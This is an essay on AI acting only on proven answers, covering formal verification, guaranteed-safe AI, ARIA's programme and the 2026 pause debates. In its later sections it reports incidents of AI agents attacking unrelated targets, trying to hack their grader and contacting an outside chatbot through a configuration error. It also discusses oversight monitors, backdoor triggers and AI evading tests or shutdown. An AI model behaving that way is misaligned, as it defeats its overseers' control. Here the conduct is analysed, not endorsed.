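This analysis treated each possible case separately, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and believe they more or less understand the network. For a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers, they could describe five of the 16 neurons (one holds the largest number read so far, excluding the latest), but couldn't use this to estimate the network's accuracy well. By comparison, the random networks with four hidden layers in the 2026 experiments had more than 300,000 weights.

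These networks were much easier to replace than to explain. The trained network for ten numbers is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The researchers' hand-designed network, which has a few more neurons, is right 99 per cent of the time, and an ordinary program of a few lines is always right. But nobody can write such a program for most of what large models do.

### If there is no short explanation

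Critics of this programme can object that large models may have no short explanation. A language model stores many facts, such as the names of rivers and mayors, and no formula much shorter than the facts themselves could generate them. The evidence on arithmetic adds to the doubt, because if researchers find thousands of overlapping rules of thumb where the method children learn would do, they are unlikely to find a neat theory of how a model writes legal advice.

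ARC accepts much of this. It expects most of the structure in neural networks to be too complicated for people to understand, and says that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as hard to understand. A program would read the explanation, so people wouldn't need to understand it. The explanation also doesn't have to account for everything. Suppose a circuit has 100 binary inputs but only the first ten affect its output, and it outputs 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. There may be no reason for that figure. The explanation only has to identify which inputs matter, and the estimator can then try all 1,024 combinations.

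It is still unclear whether anyone could find such explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thinks it very likely that every surprising result of a computation has an explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. He is less confident that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so that a search similar to training could produce both, and puts the chance of this at less than even. He notes that people can easily measure how often GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, solves simple mathematics problems, but nobody can predict the figure by analysing how the model works. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems outdo its researchers.

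An unreadable explanation also gives up much of what people wanted from explicit rules, because an engineer couldn't inspect it for mistakes. ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify the explanation either. It considers it enough of a guarantee if the search for explanations works well on average across training runs. The presumption of independence is least reliable when something has arranged a coincidence on purpose, as a person might by hiding a trigger in the weights. Wu and colleagues expect that handling such cases will require a record of how the weights were chosen.

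If the programme succeeds, it would still address the serious worry that a network with a perfect test record may fail badly in a situation the tests never included. An engineer could estimate the chance of such a failure at about one in a billion without running a billion trials. But no one could act on that estimate if unproved answers were banned.

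## Systems that may guess but act only on what is proved

A system that is allowed to give only proved answers can still use guesswork to find them. Engineers can build it in two parts. The first part looks for answers in whatever way works best, perhaps with a neural network, and has to supply a proof with each one. The second is a small program that checks the proof and blocks the answer if the proof fails. Nobody has to understand or trust the first part, so it could use opaque learned heuristics.

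### Finding a proof and checking it

The design only makes sense if checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. A program can check the proof by going through the list once, whereas the number of candidates to search when looking for a proof grows exponentially with the proof's length, as it did for the Logic Theorist.

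*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of a proof checker for Metamath, a formal language that can express all of mainstream mathematics. The checker is 300 lines of Python, which a careful programmer can read in an afternoon, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write programs and proofs, but not the checker.

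Good guesses can make the search for a proof much shorter. Suppose a proof involves 40 yes-or-no choices, which gives about a trillion candidates. If a language model correctly guesses a statement that the proof reaches halfway through, two searches of 20 choices each are enough, with about two million candidates in total.

Being able to check proofs quickly doesn't guarantee that a short proof exists, as we saw with the pigeons and boxes. If the shortest proof is too long to find or store, the system has to abstain even when its answer is right.

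### Code that arrives with a proof

George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea for ordinary software in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. It lets people run a stranger's program without trusting the stranger. Suppose a courier firm's computer stores 20 delivery times in memory slots 0 to 19, and an outside supplier offers a program that adds them up.

1. The firm publishes a safety policy. Here, the program may read only slots 0 to 19.
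2. The supplier writes the program. It sets a counter i to 0 and, as long as i is less than 20, adds the contents of slot i to the total and raises i by one. The supplier attaches a hint that i is never negative.
3. A standard tool turns the program, the hint and the policy into statements that together guarantee obedience to the policy. The hint must hold at the start (0 ≥ 0). Each round of the loop must preserve it (if i ≥ 0, then i + 1 ≥ 0). And every slot the program reads must be a permitted one (if i ≥ 0 and i < 20, then i is between 0 and 19).
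4. The supplier proves these statements and sends the proof along with the program.
5. The firm runs the tool again on the program it has received, checks the proof against the resulting statements, and runs the program only if the proof passes.

The last step protects the firm against mistakes and tampering. If somebody changes the 20 in the loop to 21, the firm's tool produces the statement "if i ≥ 0 and i < 21, then i is between 0 and 19". This is false when i is 20, so no proof of it can pass. The supplier can guess the hint or get it from a language model, because a wrong hint only makes the proof fail.

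The guarantee covers only the policy. A program that added up the slot numbers instead of the delivery times would also pass, and it would report a total of 190 every day. The firm can rule this out by also specifying the right total, but specifications can still have gaps. Kornai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a script that deletes from one folder every file that also appears in another. They judged the script correct, but a user who carelessly enters the same folder twice loses everything in it. A proof that the script did what they had asked would not have prevented this.

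Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof-carrying code to the most powerful AI. Secure hardware would run only programs that came with a proof that they met the required specification. A DNA synthesiser would need a proof of safety before making anything, and a drone would need one before taking off. They divide the work into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they thought machine learning was already better than people at discovering algorithms for many tasks. They wanted people to stay in charge of specifications, with help from AI, and considered writing the code and proving it correct the hard parts.

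They expect that the programs people deploy this way will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They think little is lost by this, since neural networks are remarkable for how they learn algorithms rather than how they run them. But this assumes that what a network learns can be written as a compact algorithm, and so far researchers have extracted such algorithms only from very small networks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a physicist who could program a method she had discovered for steering a rocket, but not the method by which she recognises her mother.

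### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for guarantees about what a system does to the world, not only what happens inside a computer. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states in terms of that model which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the model, even if the AI itself is opaque.

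Suppose a neural network proposes speeds for a driverless van. In the world model, the van starts to brake half a second after the command and then slows by 5 metres per second every second, and pedestrians move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. The specification requires that the van can always stop before it reaches anyone.

The network proposes 10 metres per second. At that speed the van covers 5 metres before the brakes act and 10 metres while braking. Stopping takes 2.5 seconds in total, in which a pedestrian could walk 5 metres towards the van. The verifier can therefore approve the speed if nobody is within 20 metres, and must block it otherwise.

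The model allows for every movement the pedestrian could make up to a limit, rather than predicting where they will go, and the proof covers all of these movements. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way because a model of people that was both readable and highly accurate would amount to a general AI. The disadvantage is excessive caution. If the model also allows for people who sprint at 8 metres per second, the van needs 35 clear metres and has to crawl along any busy street.

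A specification can set a maximum probability of harm, so a guarantee does not have to rule out harm entirely. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with informal testing near the bottom and a proof that people can read and check at the top. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. They also rank world models, from opaque learned simulators up to models formally verified against the laws of physics.

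They think testing alone is too weak, since testers can miss serious failures and an AI system might behave differently when it detects a test. They compare AI development with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is a good argument for explicit models but a weaker one for proof, because engineers also rely on generous safety margins and regular inspection.

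The van's guarantee fails if the model is wrong. On a wet road that reduces braking to 4 metres per second every second, the van needs 23.5 clear metres instead of 20, and the proof that it will stop in time no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this risk. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that someone has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

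(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The value of ε has to come from experience with the model, not from the proof.

They therefore want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the van brakes more weakly than the model allows, a simpler backup controller takes over and stops it safely. The verifier's approval can also expire after a fixed time, so each proof has to cover only a short time ahead.

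### ARIA's programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, has been testing these ideas since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme whose first director was Dalrymple. The programme was meant to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in real industries, and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

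ARIA has since given up part of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so improving the verification tools now made more sense than investing in specialised AI systems to use them. The agency cancelled its machine-learning work and moved the £18 million budgeted for it to the tools. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the new director, Ammann, added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

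ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, gives another reason for the change. The original plan assumed that the makers of high-risk AI might not release it openly, an assumption ARIA now considers false. A gatekeeper offers little protection against a model that anyone can run without one. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical equipment, but first-round projects continue, including one on medicine supply chains. Another funding cycle opened in September 2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

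None of this shows that the design fails. ARIA lost confidence that others would adopt the gatekeeper in time, but it kept the tools. The programme is now concentrating on software, where the world model is easiest to write, and Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices.

Ammann also expects that as AI takes over proving, trust will increasingly rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. AI agents may help write these too. One open question she lists is how much help people can get from AI without knowing how well aligned and reliable it is.

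### Whether anyone can vouch for the model

The best-known critique of these proposals is Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson points out that a proof applies to a system of symbols, and that nobody can prove the symbols match the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to establish that bugs in its landing software would not make the landing fail. They proved nothing about the physical landing, or about whether a transistor would break. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

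Dickson adds that the worst dangers from AI involve people, whom nobody can model in the necessary detail. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Nobody can collect the starting data either. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Even if a manufacturer supplied a proof that its DNA synthesiser was safe, the buyer would still have to establish that her machine matched the one described in the proof, with no faulty parts or hidden changes.

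One reader who commented on the post called this a straw man, because a useful proof about DNA need not simulate a human body. A synthesiser could compare each order with a list of known pathogens, and a proof that it never makes anything on the list seems feasible. That is a fair reply, but the list would omit pathogens that nobody has yet identified. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious system, which would verify for any given sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. Dickson's objection still applies to that system. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

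Omohundro replied in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be verifiable. This is a good answer to the objection that no program can check every other program. He also argued that the known laws of physics completely describe everyday phenomena. Another participant doubted that this helps, since nobody can derive the details of how water freezes from those laws without relying on observations of freezing water. Both may be right, because the laws can be complete even if there are too few usable models.

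Another participant in that discussion drew a distinction that seems more useful, between proving that a program behaves as intended and proving that it harms nothing else. A programmer can prove that a controller will never run two motors in opposite directions at the same time. But to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, she would need a description of every server the program might contact, including any undiscovered faults. A world model can therefore be too large to write down even if it covers only digital systems.

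Dickson described supporters of guaranteed safe AI as promising failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe objected that the proposal allows specifications to include probabilities and does not depend on eliminating failure. Martinez Suñe is right about the proposal, but somebody still has to justify the probabilities, and for a new kind of pathogen there may be little to base them on.

Dalrymple and colleagues already considered the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit so that others can challenge them. This seems right, and it is probably the best reason to build such models, but it leaves the beliefs unproved. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate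 world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI's own model might be unreadable, and because a verifier has to rule out every plan that does unacceptable harm, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety without proof is an illusion. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find out how. The inference from no proof to a possible violation holds for a machine that someone has described completely. But a proof can exist and be far too long to find, for example if it has to go through 10⁹⁰ states one by one. The lack of a known proof is therefore weak evidence that a violation exists, and a violation may be just as hard to find.

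One critic, commenting on a supporter's post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, which the monitor helps to test. Still, if a van relies on its monitor to detect wet roads, its safety depends partly on ordinary engineering rather than proof. Even some opponents of building superintelligence don't ask for a proof of safety. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that such a proof would not guarantee how an AI actually behaves, because people might be wrong about how the world works.

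### What people have verified so far

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code matched their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including developing tools, while the kernel took a little over two to design and write. At the same rate, ten million lines of code would take about 23,000 person-years, and Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with size.

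In a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter. But seL4's original proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. One such method is to read a row of memory cells so rapidly that bits in the neighbouring row change.

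Verifying neural networks is harder because nobody designed their parts to have separate, readable functions. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Methods have since improved, and the problems in the field's 2022 annual competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A language model with 70 billion parameters is still about 500 times larger.

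The properties are also modest. A typical one is that the network gives a particular photograph the same label after any sufficiently small change to its pixels. This is precise and sometimes provable, but it concerns only pictures very close to that photograph. It does not establish that the label was right or that the network will recognise a blocked road in a new picture, because nobody has a specification for that. (The compact proofs of small transformers' accuracy avoided this problem by using a task with an exact definition.)

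Language models have become useful for writing verified programs. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a test in 2025 with 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model has to write a program and a proof that a checker will accept. Existing models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies programs in the language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. The problems differed between languages, so the figures are not a fair comparison of the languages. Most of the programs were far shorter than an operating system.

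VERINA, another benchmark from 2025, tested the separate stages on 189 small problems in Lean. With one attempt per problem, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4 per cent of them, an adequate specification for 51 per cent and a successful proof for 3.6 per cent. Newer models probably do much better. The low score for proofs is the least dangerous of the three, since the checker automatically rejects a failed proof. A wrong specification can pass every check unless a person notices the mistake.

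Even in mathematics, AI systems have produced more answers than have been formally checked. If each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts has one main result, a ban on answers without a formal proof would have let through the 42 per cent with a Lean formalisation, about 300, and held back about 420. That would probably have delayed much sound mathematics to stop a smaller number of errors. Mathematicians can tolerate the delay, but they would still need to check that the formal statements of the 300 results let through match the papers.

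Mathematicians have a checker and an agreed set of axioms, but programmers usually have no formal specification. Ammann writes that AI agents now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months.

### What the system has to decline

A system that follows this design may guess freely in its search. The guesses can't make a proof wrong, but they can still affect safety. If 50 plans all satisfy the specification, an untrusted AI can pick the one that best suits its own aims. Running the AI during the search can also be a risk. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns only mathematics and computer science, so that it knows little about the outside world.

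A checker that requires a proof for every output removes guessing from the decision to accept an answer, but only for the properties in the specification. It has the considerable advantage of working no matter which AI produced the answer. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on another company's language model, which may change without notice and undermine any safety argument about the old version. The checker does not depend on the model staying the same.

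The premises still contain guesses, both in the world model and in the specification. The design makes these guesses explicit, so people can argue about them and a monitor can sometimes detect wrong ones.

The main drawback is the amount of work the system has to turn down. A critic replying to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be left if people used AI only for tasks they could formally verify. Examples from Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that this fraction varies greatly between fields. For translating a program from one language to another, the specification is that both versions do the same thing and that the new one is free of certain listed weaknesses. That is demanding but precise, at least for simple programs. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and for a medical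 system it is to "precisely diagnose diseases". Nobody has yet turned these aims into formal specifications broad enough for the job.

A system banned from acting on unproved answers would have to decline most diagnosis, teaching and legal advice, or pass its suggestions to a person who decides whether to accept them without proof. It could still write secure software, plan delivery rounds and keep machinery within limits that engineers have modelled well. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to develop verified tools but considers this approach uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. A company that used only verified answers would compete with companies that accepted good guesses, and would have no product to offer for many tasks.

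## The option of not building powerful systems

Anyone who wants AI to act only on proof, and who accepts that capable systems have to guess, seems bound to conclude that people shouldn't build powerful ones. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A powerful system is safe enough to build only if it does not guess.
2. A powerful system has to guess.

Therefore nobody should build a powerful system.

The theorems, the history of logic programs and the head-to-head tests all concern the second line. Someone who thinks good guesses can be safe enough could accept all this evidence and keep building powerful systems.

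The argument also works only if "guess" means the same thing in both premises. The evidence that capable systems must guess is strongest when "guess" is defined broadly enough to include assuming that a bridge is open. The concern is only about rules that nobody can read, in a system that may have learned an aim nobody chose. If the first premise is about unreadable rules and the second is about any unproved step, the conclusion doesn't follow.

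### Whether safety forbids guessing

The argument for the first line is that nobody can undo some errors. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and correcting the fault, which works only if people survive the early failures.

This worry became more concrete in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm like this one could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei's company sells AI, though his forecast is unflattering to the industry.

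The incident also suggests that the danger came from what the agents were trying to achieve rather than from their guessing, which was good enough to let them break in. A machine that acted only on proof would have the same reason to tamper with its grader if it could prove that tampering would raise its score. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, would accept any change to its code that provably raised its expected score, whether or not the score measured what its designers wanted.

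People also accept aircraft and medicines without proof that they are safe, relying instead on tests, wide margins and monitoring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei grants that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero but thinks the right choices can make them very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The objection is fair, since safeguards that work today may not work on much stronger systems.

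The earlier rule for when a system should answer or abstain also applies to deciding whether to build one. If a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as success would be good, and not building causes no loss, people should build only if they are more than 99.9 per cent sure of success, a very demanding standard that still falls short of proof. But if not building leaves an even chance that a rival causes the same disaster, the expected loss from not building is half the loss from the disaster. The threshold then drops to about 50 per cent, ignoring any good the rival's system might do. The case for not building therefore depends heavily on what others would do.

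Delaying powerful systems is easier to justify than never building them, because the risk may fall in the meantime. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent today and two years of research would halve it, waiting makes sense as long as the benefits lost in those two years, plus any added danger from rivals, come to less than a twentieth of the harm from a disaster. Nobody knows the actual numbers. A decision not to build therefore also rests on unproved predictions, and anyone who favours abstaining can't consistently hold that acting on guesses is always too dangerous.

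### Who wants to stop, and why

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early case for abstaining in his 2000 essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could misuse them without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He proposed giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His argument doesn't depend on how machines reason, because a robot that copies itself without limit would be just as dangerous if someone had proved its program correct.

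Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closer to objecting to heuristics in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the kind of worry behind their argument. Training may leave an AI with strange drives and heuristics that happened to earn high rewards. Those drives could lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system or in situations unlike its training.

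Soares gave a related reason in an exchange summarised in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. He thinks an AI trained to do research that really advances science will very probably acquire dangerous subgoals unless its developers take specific countermeasures, few of which exist. These subgoals could include gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, which help with almost any aim. Critics reply that although power can be useful for many aims, it does not follow that a trained system will seek it, let alone seek enough to endanger everyone.

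Both arguments concern what an AI ends up pursuing, and the lack of proof is not the problem in either. Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for a proof of safety on their website.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. A system that relies on heuristic guessing could meet both conditions.

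In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Sanders's reason was that a system smarter than people could act independently of human control.

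The best-known proposals for stopping do not rest on the claim that capable systems must guess. Joy and Sanders would have much the same objections to a superintelligence that reasoned only by proof. Yudkowsky and Soares might have fewer, but only if its builders had also given it the right aim.

### What a proof of impossibility would add

Paul Christiano thought a clear reason why safe AI could not match unsafe AI would help persuade developers to coordinate. According to Jessica Taylor, he expected most technical problems to have either a solution or an obstruction of this kind, so he wanted researchers to look for both. An obstruction would also show them which easier problem to try next.

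Taylor's example resembles the driver's problem of predicting traffic jams in conditions she had not seen. When new cases clearly differ from the old ones, no learner can tell from the old ones alone which rules will still work.

That generality would make an obstruction persuasive. If one laboratory reports that it failed to make a method safe, its rivals can hope to do better. A proof that covers all their methods would remove that hope, much as physics has discouraged people from investing in perpetual motion machines.

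Nobody has found an obstruction of this kind for safe AI in general. Rice's theorem and the results of Panigrahy and Sharan limit checkers that must handle a very wide range of programs, but they don't show that any particular powerful program is unsafe. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that powerful AI built with current methods is unlikely to be safe, but it explicitly allows that safe AI is possible. A developer can answer such an argument by promising better methods.

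A reader who replied to Taylor doubted that researchers would ever find a general obstruction. He thought that safe and efficient designs almost certainly exist but will take much more time and money to build than unsafe ones, for many messy reasons. An impossibility result would cover only a tiny part of possible designs. If he is right, the case for coordination will have to rest on evidence about time, money and risk.

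A proof that capable systems must guess would be an obstacle only for people who already think safety forbids guessing. A proof that nobody could control a powerful system would concern many more people. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, though neither company has had to act on these commitments.

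### Limiting power without banning guesses

Some people who fear superintelligence would still build systems that do one job. This limits a system's power, which is different from banning guessing. A chess program with a trained network guesses at nearly every move, so it breaks the ban on unproved answers, but it threatens nobody because the worst it can do is lose a game. A system that ran a country's electricity grid by plans it had proved optimal might satisfy the ban and still have more power than people would want to give it.

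Limiting a model's breadth does not guarantee safety, since a model trained only to design viruses would be very narrow but also dangerous. It could also make models less useful. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with help from a research version of Anthropic's model Claude. According to Exame, the communities around Lean and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified it. In this case, a model that guesses helped to find a proof that others could check. Claude is a general model, and it is unclear whether a narrow one could have helped as much.

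In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a different restriction. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part, a world model, would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a dispatcher asked how likely a delivery plan was to injure someone, it might answer one in 100,000. The same system could act as a guardrail for an AI agent by blocking any action whose estimated risk exceeded a limit.

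Both parts would be neural networks, so their estimates would be learned guesses. The design is aimed at the danger that a system will pursue a goal nobody chose, which is a better target than guessing, but it doesn't fully remove that danger. Someone could list 1,000 possible actions, ask the predictor which was most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out and repeat. The predictor and its user would then together behave like an agent. The predictor's safety would depend on who could use it and for what.

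OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, which could rise as confidence in safety measures grew, in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI's proposal doesn't restrict breadth or agency, and it would keep open the development that Sanders wants to prohibit permanently.

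### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). No leading company had tried a pause before, so the lack of a precedent is no longer a reason to dismiss any pause in AI development as unrealistic.

In his September essay, which shares its name with the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, Amodei tried to turn such decisions into a common policy. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing did not mean halting training.

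He thought a pause would have made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could now make good use of the extra time by studying current models. This is a good answer to the complaint that delay only postpones the problem, but it also supports building systems until they are dangerous enough to be worth studying.

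Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was making the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. ETV Bharat reported that month that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. President Donald Trump resisted calls for more government oversight. At the end of September, he and several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which was voluntary.

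By then OpenAI had paused training again, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, training restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

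OpenAI also built a central off switch called Control Room. In any research job, the software running a model must get approval from Control Room before the model produces an answer. If staff or an automatic monitor stop the job, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks every request until it recovers. The Insider reports that a monitor of this kind caught the September incident. The monitor is also an AI model, so OpenAI relies on one system that makes learned guesses to check another, though the switch itself follows a simple rule.

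In November, Exame, citing an investigation by the news site Axios, reported that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had become harder to control in internal tests and that some might never reach the public. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for limiting the most powerful systems until people could reliably control them. Neither company announced a general halt, and OpenAI released the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November.

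On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he said no incident had prompted the delay. The company would also wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to research the abilities of the next. He wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so that AI could not improve itself in a rapid loop without people checking each step. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which would make up part of the lost time. It adds that the company might extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January.

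A leading company can therefore stop part of its work for several weeks and recover, and a few weeks can be enough to fix a known fault. These pauses are much weaker evidence that the whole industry could stop for years, because the companies chose when to restart, kept other work going and did not give up building more powerful systems. Pausing may also have been less of a sacrifice than it looked, since a model that escapes its test environment is a commercial problem too.

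### Lost benefits and determined rivals

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is even partly right, a long halt to building powerful systems would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. But his estimate is a guess, and fewer people would die during a halt if narrow tools could produce many of the same treatments.

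He considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The strength of this argument depends on what the main risk is. Who builds the AI matters a great deal if the risk is that a government will use it to oppress or attack people. But if the risk is that nobody can control the system, building it first helps only if one's own system is easier to control than the rival's. Thezvi makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's hope of starting a "race to the top" on safety by setting a good example as a leading developer. Running that race also pushes others to build superintelligence faster, which is a bad trade-off if even the best developer's safety standard is still inadequate.

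Competition can also weaken good intentions within one country. OpenAI has acknowledged that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. A law would spread such burdens more evenly, which is why Amodei now asks for one. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Casar responds that lawmakers should ban AI too powerful for people to control. But the Sanders–Casar bill has not left committee. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive it in January 2027, when the new Congress meets. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. The bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

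### Where to draw the line

A ban also needs a threshold that inspectors can check. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Computers have long beaten people at particular tasks, as TechRadar points out, so regulators would have to decide how many tasks a system must beat people at, and by how much. The second half of the definition is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test it by letting a system try. If a test stops short of that, regulators have to guess what the system would have done.

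Regulators can measure computing power more easily. Landes reports that the bill's temporary pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would pass that limit in under 12 days. A data centre of this size needs a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a system can do. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's amount each year, after three years a developer could match a system at the limit with about 4 per cent of the computing.

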